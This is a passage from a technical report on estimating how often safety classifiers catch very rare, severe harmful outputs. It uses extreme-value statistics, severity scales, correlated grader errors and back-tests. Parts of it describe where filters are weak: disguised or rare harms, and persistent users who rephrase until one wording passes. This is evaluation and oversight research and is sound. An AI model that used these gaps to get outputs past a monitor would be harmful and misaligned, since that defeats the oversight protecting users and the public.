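The first factor is the hit rate counted at the starting base rate, where 200 of the 500 most severe cases also have scores in the top 500. The second factor extrapolates to lower base rates, reducing the hit rate H by 44% for each tenfold drop.

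Because the classifier is recalibrated, its frequency bias is 1, and the formulas from the third section become

CSI = H/(2 − H)

OR = H[1 − p(2 − H)] / [p(1 − H)²].

Two fitted numbers therefore give every measure at any base rate below p0:

| Base rate (p) | Events in 10,000 cases | H | 95% range for H | CSI | OR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 500 | 0.40 | counted directly | 0.25 | 20 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.27 | 0.19 to 0.34 | 0.15 | 49 |
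| 0.001 | 10 | 0.15 | 0.07 to 0.27 | 0.081 | 210 |
| 0.0001 | 1 | 0.085 | 0.024 to 0.22 | 0.044 | 1,000 |
| 0.000001 | 0.01 | 0.027 | 0.003 to 0.14 | 0.014 | 28,000 |

At a base rate of one in ten thousand, the data contain a single event, so a direct estimate of H could only be 0 or 1. The model's estimate is 0.085.

Older models of joint extremes would have given a very different answer. Heffernan and Tawn (2004) explain in *A conditional approach for multivariate extreme values* that many of them assume two quantities are either independent in the tail or asymptotically dependent, in which case H levels off above zero. An evaluator who assumed asymptotic dependence and had counted a hit rate of 0.40 at 5% might expect roughly the same rate at one in ten thousand, nearly five times the fitted value.

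Wadsworth and Tawn point out that this mistake may not be visible in the data. Ledford and Tawn (1997) developed models that cover both kinds of tail, and they report that these models extrapolate markedly better on simulated and environmental data.

### The uncertainty of the extrapolated values

An exponential distribution has a standard deviation equal to its mean, so the standard error of η is about η/√m. In the example this is 0.8/√200, or 0.057, and the approximate 95% range for η is 0.69 to 0.91. Substituting the ends of this range into the formula for H gives the ranges in the table. The CSI and the odds ratio both rise with H, so their ranges can be calculated from the ends of the range for H. At a base rate of one in ten thousand, the CSI is between 0.012 and 0.12 and the odds ratio is between about 250 and 3,600.

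Small errors in η matter more the further the evaluator extrapolates. In this example, each additional tenfold drop in the base rate multiplies the ratio between the two ends of the range by about 2.3. The ratio is 9 at one in ten thousand and about 46 at one in a million. At one in a million, the evaluator can conclude little more from the fit than that the classifier misses most events.

The range narrows slowly as data are added. With 40,000 cases and the same estimates, the range at one in ten thousand would narrow to between 0.047 and 0.14. Even so, the tail model needs far fewer cases than direct testing. If the model is right, 10,000 cases are enough to give the original interval. To get an interval as wide from a direct test, an evaluator would need about 45 events, of which the classifier caught four, and finding them would take about 450,000 random cases.

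The errors in η and κ are also linked. If η is really 0.69, the same 200 cases imply a κ of 1.55, and if it is 0.91, they imply 0.54. Varying η while keeping κ at 0.85 therefore gives too wide a range for H, from 0.013 to 0.34 at a base rate of one in ten thousand. *A Probability Model for Verifying Deterministic Forecasts of Extreme Events*, the full paper on Ferro's method, accounts for this link by deriving joint confidence regions for η and κ.

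Even the correct range omits some sources of uncertainty. De Carvalho and Ramos warn that simple estimates of η understate its uncertainty because they ignore the error in converting the data to a common scale, here by using ranks. Cases may also depend on each other, as with rainfall on consecutive days or repeated requests from one user. An evaluator can allow for both by resampling whole days or users, recalculating the ranks and repeating the fit many times, but this does not account for the possibility that the power law is wrong.

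Because η cannot exceed 1, the estimate is set to 1 whenever the average excess is above 1, and the fitted hit rate is then the same at every base rate below p0. This can make the classifier look better on catastrophic events than it is. If the true η is 0.95 and m is 200, the average excess is above 1 by chance in about 23% of samples. In such cases, the lower end of the range for η is more informative than the estimate.

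### Choosing the starting base rate

A larger p0 includes more cases in the fit, which makes the estimates more precise. But the model holds only for small p, so a larger p0 may also bias them.

The bivariate normal distribution shows the size of both effects, because its exact hit rates are known. With a correlation of 0.65, the limiting value of η is 0.825, and the exact hit rate at a base rate of one in ten thousand is 0.070. The table gives the results that Ferro's formulas would approach with unlimited data, and the margin of error for a sample of 10,000. The figures were calculated for this report.

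| Starting base rate (p0) | Cases above w0 | Fitted η | Fitted H at one in ten thousand | 95% margin for H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 427 | 0.78 | 0.060 | a factor of 2.3 either way |
| 5% | 175 | 0.78 | 0.063 | a factor of 3.2 |
| 1% | 22 | 0.79 | 0.068 | a factor of 11 |

The fit underestimates the hit rate in every row, because the hit rate of normal data falls a little more slowly as the event becomes rarer. The bias is 14% with a p0 of 10% and about 2% with a p0 of 1%. For a sample of this size, the bias is small compared with the random error, and the largest p0 is clearly the best of the three. With a million cases, the margin of error for a p0 of 10% would shrink to about 9%, which is less than the bias, and either of the smaller values would do better.

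The exact answer is unknown for real data, so evaluators rely on diagnostic plots. One shows the estimate of η for a range of p0. If the model holds below some base rate, the estimates should stay roughly level as p0 decreases further, apart from growing random error. Another plots the logarithm of the share of cases with Z above z against z. Above w0, the points should lie near a straight line with slope −1/η. A bend there means the hit rate does not yet follow the power law.

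These plots can rule out a bad p0, but they cannot confirm that the line stays straight beyond the data. In the normal example, the fitted η rises by only 0.016 as p0 falls from 10% to 1%, while its standard error grows from 0.04 to 0.17, so the plot would look level even though η is still well below its limit. Ferro therefore wants forecasters to question the model's assumptions using their knowledge of the physical processes as well as plots and tests.

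### Ferro's simulation and the mid-Wales forecasts

Ferro tested the method on simulated pairs from a bivariate normal distribution with a correlation of 0.8, for which η is 0.9. He estimated the hit rate both directly and with the model, at base rates between about 1% and 9%, and compared the bias, standard deviation and root mean squared error of the two estimates. He concluded that the model gives more precise estimates of forecast quality. The simulation tests precision fairly but is less demanding about extrapolation, because normal data meet the theoretical conditions and 1% is not a very low base rate.

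He also compared two regional weather models, the Met Office's Unified Model and ALADIN, on their forecasts of daily rainfall in mid-Wales from 1 January 2005 to 11 November 2006. Each weather model becomes a single point on a chart of κ against η, and one with higher values of both is better at every base rate the tail model covers.

Ferro then plotted the CSI for events that occur on average once in 10 days to once in 500 days, which correspond to daily totals of roughly 10 to 40 millimetres. The fitted curve changed smoothly, but the direct estimates broke down for the rarest events because the period has only 680 days. It contains about seven 100-day events and one 500-day event, and with one event and one flag, the direct CSI can only be 0 or 1.

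A power law gives a smooth curve whatever the data, so the smoothness is not evidence that the fitted CSI is correct. The sample is also too small to rank the two systems unless their η values differ greatly. Even with a p0 of 10%, at most 68 days could be in the top tenth of both forecasts and observations, so an η of 0.8 would have a standard error of at least 0.1.

### The restriction to recalibrated classifiers

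Ferro states the main restriction, that the model describes how the forecasts would perform if they were perfectly calibrated. This is because the ranks from step 1 give the order of the scores but not the threshold at which the operator flags a case. The fitted H at a base rate of one in ten thousand is therefore the hit rate of a classifier that flags one case in ten thousand.

If the filter in the worked example flags 1% of all outputs whatever the base rate, the fit describes it correctly at a base rate of 1%. At a base rate of one in ten thousand, the filter raises 100 times as many flags as there are events, so its hit rate must be at least the 0.085 in the table and is probably much higher. The evaluator needs a model that treats the share of flagged cases, q, separately from the base rate, p.

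### Unequal shares of flags and events

Ramos and Ledford (2009), in *An alternative point process framework for modelling multivariate extreme values*, work with such a model. For small p and q, it makes the share of all cases that are hits

pH ≈ (pq)^(1/(2η)) × a slowly changing factor.

In the limit, the factor depends only on the ratio of p to q. When p and q are equal, this is Ferro's model. If the factor is the same for every ratio, it equals κ. Multiplying the number of flags by β then multiplies H by β^(1/(2η)), which is the rule given in the third section.

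The rule fails when flags greatly outnumber events. With 100 times as many flags in the worked example, it multiplies the H of 0.085 by about 18, which gives an impossible hit rate of 1.5. The factor therefore can't be the same for every ratio. Ramos and Ledford mention a similar flaw in Ledford and Tawn's 1997 method, whose formula did not always correspond to a valid probability distribution.

Their own formula, from Ramos and Ledford (2009), in *A new class of models for bivariate joint tails*, avoids this. Writing A for q/p0 and C for p/p0, the version that treats score and severity symmetrically is

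pH = (m/n) × [A^(1/η) + C^(1/η) − (A^(1/α) + C^(1/α))^(α/η)] / (2 − 2^(α/η)).

The formula applies when p and q are both below p0. The new constant α is between 0 and 1 and differs from η. The full version has another constant for asymmetry. If A and C are equal, α cancels and the formula reduces to Ferro's.

That cancellation means that the recalibrated fit contains no information about α. For the filter that flags 1% of outputs, the formula gives the following hit rates at a base rate of one in ten thousand, all with the same η and κ:

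| α | H |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.18 |
| 0.7 | 0.31 |
| 0.9 | 0.53 |
| 1 | 0.66 |

To estimate α, the evaluator has to look at how score and severity are distributed within the joint tail, not only at the smaller of the two. Ramos and Ledford do this with a likelihood method and provide tests of whether η is 1 and whether the tail is symmetric. Legrand and colleagues base their conditional risk on an extended version of the model, which they apply to classifier scores.

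The extension is most reliable when q and p differ by a moderate factor. If the classifier keeps flagging 1% of cases as the event becomes rarer, the two thresholds move apart, and a theory that assumes they rise together no longer applies.

### A fixed flagging threshold

Heffernan and Tawn explain why models of the joint tail fail here. Such models estimate the probability of a very rare combination by lowering both thresholds by the same amount on the exponential scale, into a range with data, and then correcting for the shift. For the filter that flags 1% of outputs, the flagging threshold is 4.6 on that scale, and the severity threshold for one case in ten thousand is 9.2. Lowering the severity threshold to 3.0, where 5% of cases are events, would also lower the flagging threshold by 6.2, to −1.6. Exponential scores are never negative, so every case would count as flagged.

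Their conditional approach requires only one of the two quantities to be extreme. To estimate a hit rate, the evaluator takes the cases with high severity and models the scores they receive. Both quantities are first put on a common scale with an exponential upper tail. For quantities that tend to be large together, the score x of a case with severity y is then

x = λy + y^δ × residual.

The constant λ, between 0 and 1, says how fast typical scores rise with severity, and δ says how their spread changes. Heffernan and Tawn estimate both as if the residuals were normally distributed, but then use the observed residuals instead of a normal curve. The hit rate comes from simulation:

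1. Draw a severity y above the severity threshold.
2. Draw one of the observed residuals at random.
3. Calculate x and check whether it is above the flagging threshold.
4. Repeat many times. H is the share of simulated events that are flagged.

For example, if λ and δ are both 0.5, a case with a severity of 10 and a residual of 0.3 scores 5.9. The filter's threshold is 4.6, so it flags the case. If the residual is −0.3 instead, the case scores 4.1 and the filter misses it.

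This approach uses the misses as well as the hits. In a sample of 10,000 cases with a severity threshold at the top 5%, it has 500 residuals to draw from, while Ferro's fit in the worked example uses the 200 cases that are high on both scales. It also works whether or not the two quantities are asymptotically dependent. This was useful for the Leeds air-pollution data that Heffernan and Tawn analysed, because in winter asymptotic dependence was plausible between nitric oxide and two of the other four pollutants, but not the remaining two.

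The constants must be estimated from the data even when theory supplies their limits. For a bivariate normal with a correlation of 0.65, the limits are λ = 0.42 (the square of the correlation) and δ = 0.5, and the residuals are normal. At a base rate of one in ten thousand, these limits give a hit rate of about 0.45 for a filter that flags 1% of cases, but the exact value is 0.62. Heffernan and Tawn acknowledge that convergence can be slow, and use the limits only to choose the form of the equation. They argue that the important condition in practice is that the residuals behave the same way over the whole range used for fitting and extrapolation.

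Evaluators can check whether the pattern holds within the range of severity they sampled. If it does, the residuals should show no trend with severity, and the estimates of λ, δ and H should stay stable when the fit starts from a higher severity. Beyond the most severe case in the sample, evaluators have to assume that the pattern continues. The next section discusses whether that assumption is reasonable for harmful outputs.

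A second check is to fit the model in the other direction, by modelling severity among cases with high scores. This gives an estimate of precision. The value of pH from the first fit should equal q × precision from the second, because both are the share of all cases that are hits. The method doesn't guarantee this, and Heffernan and Tawn have no general way to ensure it. They recommend comparing the two fits when score and severity are both extreme. A large disagreement would mean that at least one fit is unsuitable for extrapolation.

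## Checking whether the extrapolation holds for harmful outputs

Statisticians and forecasters have applied these tail models to rainfall, river flow and air pollution. A search of preprints found no study that fits a joint tail model to the severity of harmful outputs and a classifier's scores. Legrand and colleagues come closest, but they use river-flow data, and they remark that researchers have rarely linked extreme-value theory to work on unbalanced data. Jones and colleagues and Angell and colleagues apply extreme-value theory to language models, but they predict how likely harm is, not what share of harmful outputs a filter catches.

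Whether the method works for harmful outputs is an open question. The method needs a ranking of outputs by severity, classifier scores that still differ among the highest-scoring outputs, and a severity grader that doesn't share the classifier's mistakes. Moderate and extreme harm must also come from the same process, and the traffic must stay the same.

### A severity scale with enough steps

Ferro's fit uses ranks, so it needs only an order from least to most harmful, with few ties. Most datasets of harmful content don't provide such an order. *SafeAtlas-VL* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares nine datasets of images and text, and the longest scale, its own, has five levels. The moderation tool in *LionGuard 2* (2025) has at most two levels of severity per category, and none for insults or violence. The judge that Angell and colleagues used gives only five values, and they counted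 the top two as harmful.

Ties at the top of the scale limit how far an evaluator can extrapolate. Suppose 1% of outputs reach the highest of four levels. To find the hit rate at a base rate of one in ten thousand, the evaluator needs the hit rate for the worst 1% of outputs at that level, but the scale doesn't distinguish them from the rest.

A finer scale has to combine different aspects of harm. *FUSE* (2026) gives each response up to 25 points on each of four aspects: completeness, ease of carrying it out, accessibility of the resources, and how far it goes beyond public knowledge. A complete recipe from a library book could get 75 points and an incomplete answer containing a dangerous new idea 60, although many experts would worry more about the new idea. The four-level scale in OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) combines severity with likelihood, so a probable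 moderate harm and an improbable catastrophe can share the top level.

Severity scales may also not be comparable across topics. *BingoGuard* (Yin, Laban and colleagues, 2025) uses a separate four-level scale for each of 11 topics, so the worst profanity and the worst weapons instructions both get level 4. Grading by consequences avoids this. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), clinicians graded bad medical advice on the World Health Organization's five classes, from no harm to death. But that scale can't separate advice that might kill one patient from advice that might kill thousands.

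The graded outputs must also be a random sample, because their ranks are used to estimate base rates. The 1,250 graded conversations in *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (2026) are not a random sample, because annotators wrote the prompts to cover four severity levels. The paper states that the collection does not estimate how common harm is in natural traffic. An evaluator could reweight such a set, but only after estimating how common each level is in that traffic.

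### Scores that bunch together

Many classifiers give almost every harmful output a score close to the maximum. Yin and colleagues found that Llama Guard 3 and their own classifier, BingoGuard, gave harmful responses an average "unsafe" probability above 0.9 at all four severity levels.

A method based on ranks can use the difference between scores of 0.9990 and 0.9999, but not if both are rounded to 1.00. If 300 of 10,000 outputs have a recorded score of 1.00, no threshold flags exactly the top 100, and the evaluator can't recalibrate the classifier at a base rate of 1%. Saving unrounded log-odds usually solves this.

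Scores are harder to fix when their order has little to do with severity. *BingoGuard*'s test set has 279 queries with several responses each. Ranking the responses by their "unsafe" probabilities conflicted with ranking them by severity for 20% of these queries with Llama Guard 3, 25% with MD-Judge, another classifier, and 29% with BingoGuard. Yin and colleagues suspect the cause is training on safe and unsafe labels, which does not reward a model for distinguishing levels of severity.

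In the extreme case, the scores separate harmful from harmless outputs perfectly but are unrelated to severity among the harmful ones. If 1% of outputs are harmful, a classifier recalibrated to flag one output in ten thousand flags a random 1% of the harmful outputs, and so catches 1% of the worst ones. Its hit rate falls in proportion to the base rate, which gives a tail exponent η of 1/2, the same as for random flagging. But a filter that flags the top 1% of outputs would catch every harmful one, so the low η, though correct, would be a very misleading description of that filter.

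### Graders that share the classifier's mistakes

Grading thousands of outputs by hand is expensive, so evaluators often use language models instead. For requests and responses, Wang and colleagues based their five levels on the results of three existing safety classifiers. A case gets the top level only if all three classify it as unsafe. One of the three is Llama Guard 4, so testing Llama Guard 4 on these labels would show that it catches every top-level case, whatever its real hit rate.

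The levels mainly reflect how clearly a case is unsafe, so an unmistakable insult could get a higher level than a disguised answer that might get someone killed. They also contain some information about risk. When human annotators compared two cases, they judged the higher-level one riskier 80% of the time if the cases were at least two levels apart, and 62% of the time if the levels were adjacent.

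Using a different model as the grader helps less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that language models tend to make the same mistakes, especially when they are accurate or come from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) finds that mistakes become more alike as models become more capable. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports shared errors even between language models and a different kind of automated judge. It tested general grading rather than grading for harm, but it also found that the judges tended to grade lower than human raters, possibly because they avoided the top levels of the scale. This would matter here because a tail fit depends on those levels.

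As with errors in yes/no labels, mistakes that the grader and the classifier share usually make the hit rate look too high. Independent mistakes usually make it look too low, because they weaken the relationship between score and severity, which lowers the fitted η.

Human graders are more independent of the classifier, but they disagree with one another. Six annotators graded 200 of the *BingoGuard* responses, and each response received at least three grades. Their agreement was 0.67 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

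### Hit rates at different levels of severity

The most direct evidence on how detection changes with severity also comes from *BingoGuard*. To build its test set, Yin and colleagues had chat models rewrite harmful responses to fit each of the four levels, and human annotators kept only those that matched their level. The table gives the percentage of responses that each classifier flagged at a fixed threshold:

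| Classifier | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 2 | 8.5 | 39.7 | 73.4 | 65.6 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 10.2 | 46.4 | 77.3 | 75.3 |
| WildGuard | 6.5 | 50.0 | 86.0 | 83.4 |
| MD-Judge | 17.2 | 62.3 | 90.3 | 90.4 |
| GPT-4o | 21.1 | 68.5 | 93.4 | 93.3 |
| ShieldGemma | 14.7 | 69.9 | 93.6 | 94.3 |
| BingoGuard | 19.3 | 75.2 | 95.2 | 96.7 |

All seven classifiers catch a much larger share of harmful responses at level 3 than at level 1, which supports the view that extreme harm is more blatant and so easier to catch. Most of them stop improving between levels 3 and 4. With only 988 responses spread over four levels, most of the changes between levels 3 and 4 could be chance, and even Llama Guard 2's drop of nearly eight points is of borderline statistical significance. Still, an evaluator who fitted a curve to the first three levels would have expected a clear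 rise at level 4.

Part of the early rise comes from how Yin and colleagues defined the levels. A response gets a higher level if it is more detailed, more graphic or more supportive of the harm, and a classifier can detect all of these from the text. A calm technical answer with catastrophic uses might score lower on several of these than a violent rant.

There is also reason to expect classifiers to miss more of the most serious harm, partly because training examples of it are scarce. *HoloAegis* (2026) counts about 79,500 examples of violence and incitement in BeaverTails, a widely used safety dataset, but 2,500 of terrorism and organised crime and 1,700 of child abuse. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) merged child sexual abuse and weapons into broader classes because there was too little public data on them.

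Sandoval and Topcu added a rule that an assistant must not agree to help with a harmful request, even if its response contains nothing harmful. On one dataset, the two classifiers not trained on this rule had a detection rate about 12 percentage points lower for these violations than for the kinds they had been trained on. WildGuard, which was trained on the rule, caught 91% of them.

Classifiers also miss more harmful text when it is disguised. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) reports that OpenAI's moderation tool blocked only 46% of harmful medical queries, and attributes this to poor coverage of heavily disguised requests. Tuzhykov found a smaller effect, with the commercial filter catching 88.2% of subtle harmful messages and 93.6% of overt ones.

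A classifier can also work well on topics that are scarce in its training data. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) removed whole topics from a classifier's training data and tested it on them. The classifier did about as well as with full training on three of the four topics, but its accuracy on the fourth, copyright violations, fell to 62.2%.

Both views can be right, because outputs can become more severe in two ways. If the same kind of output becomes more explicit, the hit rate will probably rise. If a different kind of output makes up more of the severe cases, the hit rate moves towards the rate for that kind, and outputs at more common severity levels may provide little evidence about that rate.

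### Hit rates for different kinds of harm

Classifier performance varies enough between kinds of harm for this to matter. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026) reports reasonably strong results in most categories, but GPT-5.2 caught only 35% of graphic violence in one dataset, and Llama-3.1-70B caught 37% of violence. In *YouthSafe* (2025), three moderation tools each missed more than 84% of the cases involving self-harm, grooming and mental health, while a fourth missed 25%.

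*Poly-Guard* (2025) finds an even wider spread within one subject. WildGuard's hit rate ranged from 0 to 90% across six categories of legal risk. The fractions suggest that each category had only about 5 to 15 examples, so the individual figures are rough. Still, sampling error alone is unlikely to produce a range this wide.

The following invented example shows how such differences defeat an extrapolation. A filter with a fixed flagging threshold faces two kinds of harm. Common harms make up 95% of events at a base rate of 0.001, and the filter catches 90% of them at every severity. Unfamiliar harms make up the other 5%, and it catches 20% of them. Each time the evaluator raises the severity threshold by one step, common harms become ten times rarer but unfamiliar harms only half as frequent:

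| Severity threshold | Base rate (p) | Unfamiliar share of events | True hit rate | Power law through the first two rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting level | 0.001 | 5% | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| One step up | 0.00012 | 21% | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Two steps up | 0.000022 | 57% | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| Three steps up | 0.0000072 | 87% | 0.29 | 0.63 |

At the last step, the power law predicts more than twice the true hit rate. The filter still catches each kind of harm as often as it did at the start, but most events are now of the kind it usually misses. With further steps, the true hit rate approaches 0.20.

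The conditional approach of Heffernan and Tawn, which suits a fixed threshold better than a power law does, can fail in the same way. It simulates extreme cases by reusing the residuals of the events in the sample. If 5% of those events are unfamiliar harms, about 5% of the simulated events will be too, although the true share at the last step is 87%. The recommended check for a trend in the residuals might reveal the problem, but only if the sample contains enough unfamiliar harms.

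An evaluator who knew about both kinds of harm could estimate each hit rate separately and weight it by that kind's share, which gives 0.13 × 0.90 + 0.87 × 0.20 ≈ 0.29. The evaluator would have to recognise the unfamiliar kind when it makes up only five events in a hundred, and know how quickly each kind becomes rarer. If the filter caught the unfamiliar harms more reliably than the common ones, the extrapolated hit rate would instead be too low.

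### Changing traffic and people who adapt

A tail fit describes one version of a classifier and one stream of outputs, and both may change within weeks. While Tuzhykov was testing the commercial filter, its vendor issued new releases almost daily. Even within a single release, 3.2% of cases did not get the same decision in all three identical runs.

The model behind the filter changes too. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* reports that a new training method made a model's unsafe answers both less frequent and less severe. If one output in a thousand reached a given severity threshold before such an update, the base rate will be different afterwards, and the outputs above the threshold may be of different kinds.

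Monitoring can detect large changes in traffic but probably not the small ones that matter for very rare harm. Sandoval and Topcu gradually added ten new kinds of harm to a filter's traffic, and their monitor raised an alarm for every one. When the alarm was raised, the new material made up a median of 11.5% of the traffic. A new kind of catastrophic output that occurs once in a hundred thousand cases would be far too rare to trigger the alarm.

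People who adapt to the filter cause a deeper problem. Rain does not change in response to a forecast, so a weather model's errors on moderate rain may be a fair guide to its errors on heavy rain. But someone who wants a harmful output can notice what the filter blocks and try something else. The outputs they end up with are not a random sample of harmful outputs of that severity, because they have selected them for getting past the filter.

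Suppose a filter catches 90% of the ways a harmful answer might be worded. A persistent user who tries one wording after another will have nine answers blocked, on average, before one gets through. If the user then gets 20 more answers with that wording past the filter, the filter has caught 9 of 30, or 30%. The hit rate depends on which wordings the filter misses and how often people reuse them, and a sample of ordinary traffic provides little evidence about either.

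People are also likely to try harder when more is at stake. If the users who seek the most dangerous outputs are the most persistent, their adaptation lowers the hit rate most at the severities where the evaluator has no data. Jones and colleagues restrict their misuse forecasts to adversaries who do not adapt, and an extrapolated hit rate needs the same restriction.

### A back-test on rarer events

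An evaluator can partly test whether the extrapolation works for a particular filter. In a back-test, the evaluator fits the model to the more common severities, predicts the hit rate for rarer ones, and compares the prediction with events held back from the fit. Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts of harm in a similar way. They divided their queries into as many separate pairs of small and large sets as possible, fitted the model to each small set, and checked it against the large set in the same pair.

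For a recalibrated classifier, Ferro's method needs a small change, because its average includes the most extreme cases. To fit only base rates between 5% and 1%, the evaluator cuts off any case's excess at the value that corresponds to 1%, and estimates η as

η = (total of the excesses after cutting) / (number of cases that were not cut).

This is the standard estimate for an exponential distribution when the largest values are known only to exceed a limit. In the previous section's example, with 200 cases and an η of 0.8, about 27 cases would be cut. If the filter has a fixed threshold, the evaluator would instead fit the conditional approach to the more common severities.

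The fit predicts a hit rate of 0.15 at a base rate of 0.1%. Checking this requires a separate sample. A sample of 100,000 outputs would contain about 100 events, so the fit predicts about 15 hits. Given the uncertainty in η and the chance variation in such a small count, anything from roughly 4 to 30 hits would be consistent with the fit, so one back-test can rule out only a large failure of the extrapolation.

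Evaluators should repeat the test for each kind of harm, and for different periods if they can, and count how often the 95% intervals contain the observed hit rate. Even ten independent tests are weak evidence that the intervals are reliable. If the intervals contained the observed rate only 80% of the time, there would still be a 38% chance that at least nine of the ten did. Repeated splits of the same data provide even less evidence, because they share most of their events.

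In the example with two kinds of harm, a back-test could expose the mistake. The power law predicts a hit rate of 0.68 two severity steps up, but the true rate is 0.50. If the evaluator knew the first two hit rates exactly, 60 events at that severity would give about an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Finding those events by random sampling would take about 2.7 million outputs.

A smaller share of unfamiliar harms would be much harder to notice. If they made up 0.5% of events at the start instead of 5%, the power law would predict a hit rate of 0.87 two steps up, when the true value was 0.82. With 60 events, that gap is about the size of the standard error, so the model would probably pass the back-test. One step further, it would predict 0.86 when the true hit rate was 0.63. A successful back-test is evidence about the severities it covered, and there is no general rule for how far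 beyond them the model can be trusted.

### Reporting an extrapolated hit rate

Readers of a safety report can't judge an extrapolated hit rate unless they can tell which parts of it come from data. *Beyond Simulations* (2026), a study of a mental-health chatbot, is a good model for separating kinds of evidence. It reports the rate of missed crises among conversations that one part of the system had flagged, the number of misses found in the whole sample, and an upper bound on missed crises as a share of all conversations. The bound comes from clinicians' review of 600 random conversations and would be 0.5% if they found no misses. But if only 1% of conversations involved a crisis, the system could miss half of the crises and still be within that bound.

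A report of an extrapolated hit rate should state:

- The severity scale, the threshold for an event, and who or what graded the outputs. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) criticises a safety argument for leaving "severe harm" without a threshold, when car makers can use injury scales.
- The release of the classifier, its flagging threshold, and whether the hit rate describes the filter as it runs or a recalibrated version.
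- The traffic that the sample came from, its dates, and the number of events and hits at each severity, separately for each kind of harm.
- The model, the range of base rates used to fit it, and the interval for the extrapolated value, including the sources of error that the interval leaves out.
- The results of every back-test, including the failures, and how many times rarer the claimed event is than the rarest one tested.
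- Whether the figure covers people who try to get past the filter.

The central passage of such a report could be short, as in this example with invented figures. In a random sample of March traffic, the filter caught 81 of 100 outputs in the most severe 0.1%, so its hit rate for such outputs is between 72% and 88%. For the most severe 0.01%, the model predicts a hit rate of 70%, with an interval from 45% to 85%. Back-tests over a tenfold drop in the base rate succeeded for eight of nine kinds of harm, and the report gives no extrapolated figure for the ninth. The developer makes no claim about rarer events or about users who adapt to the filter.
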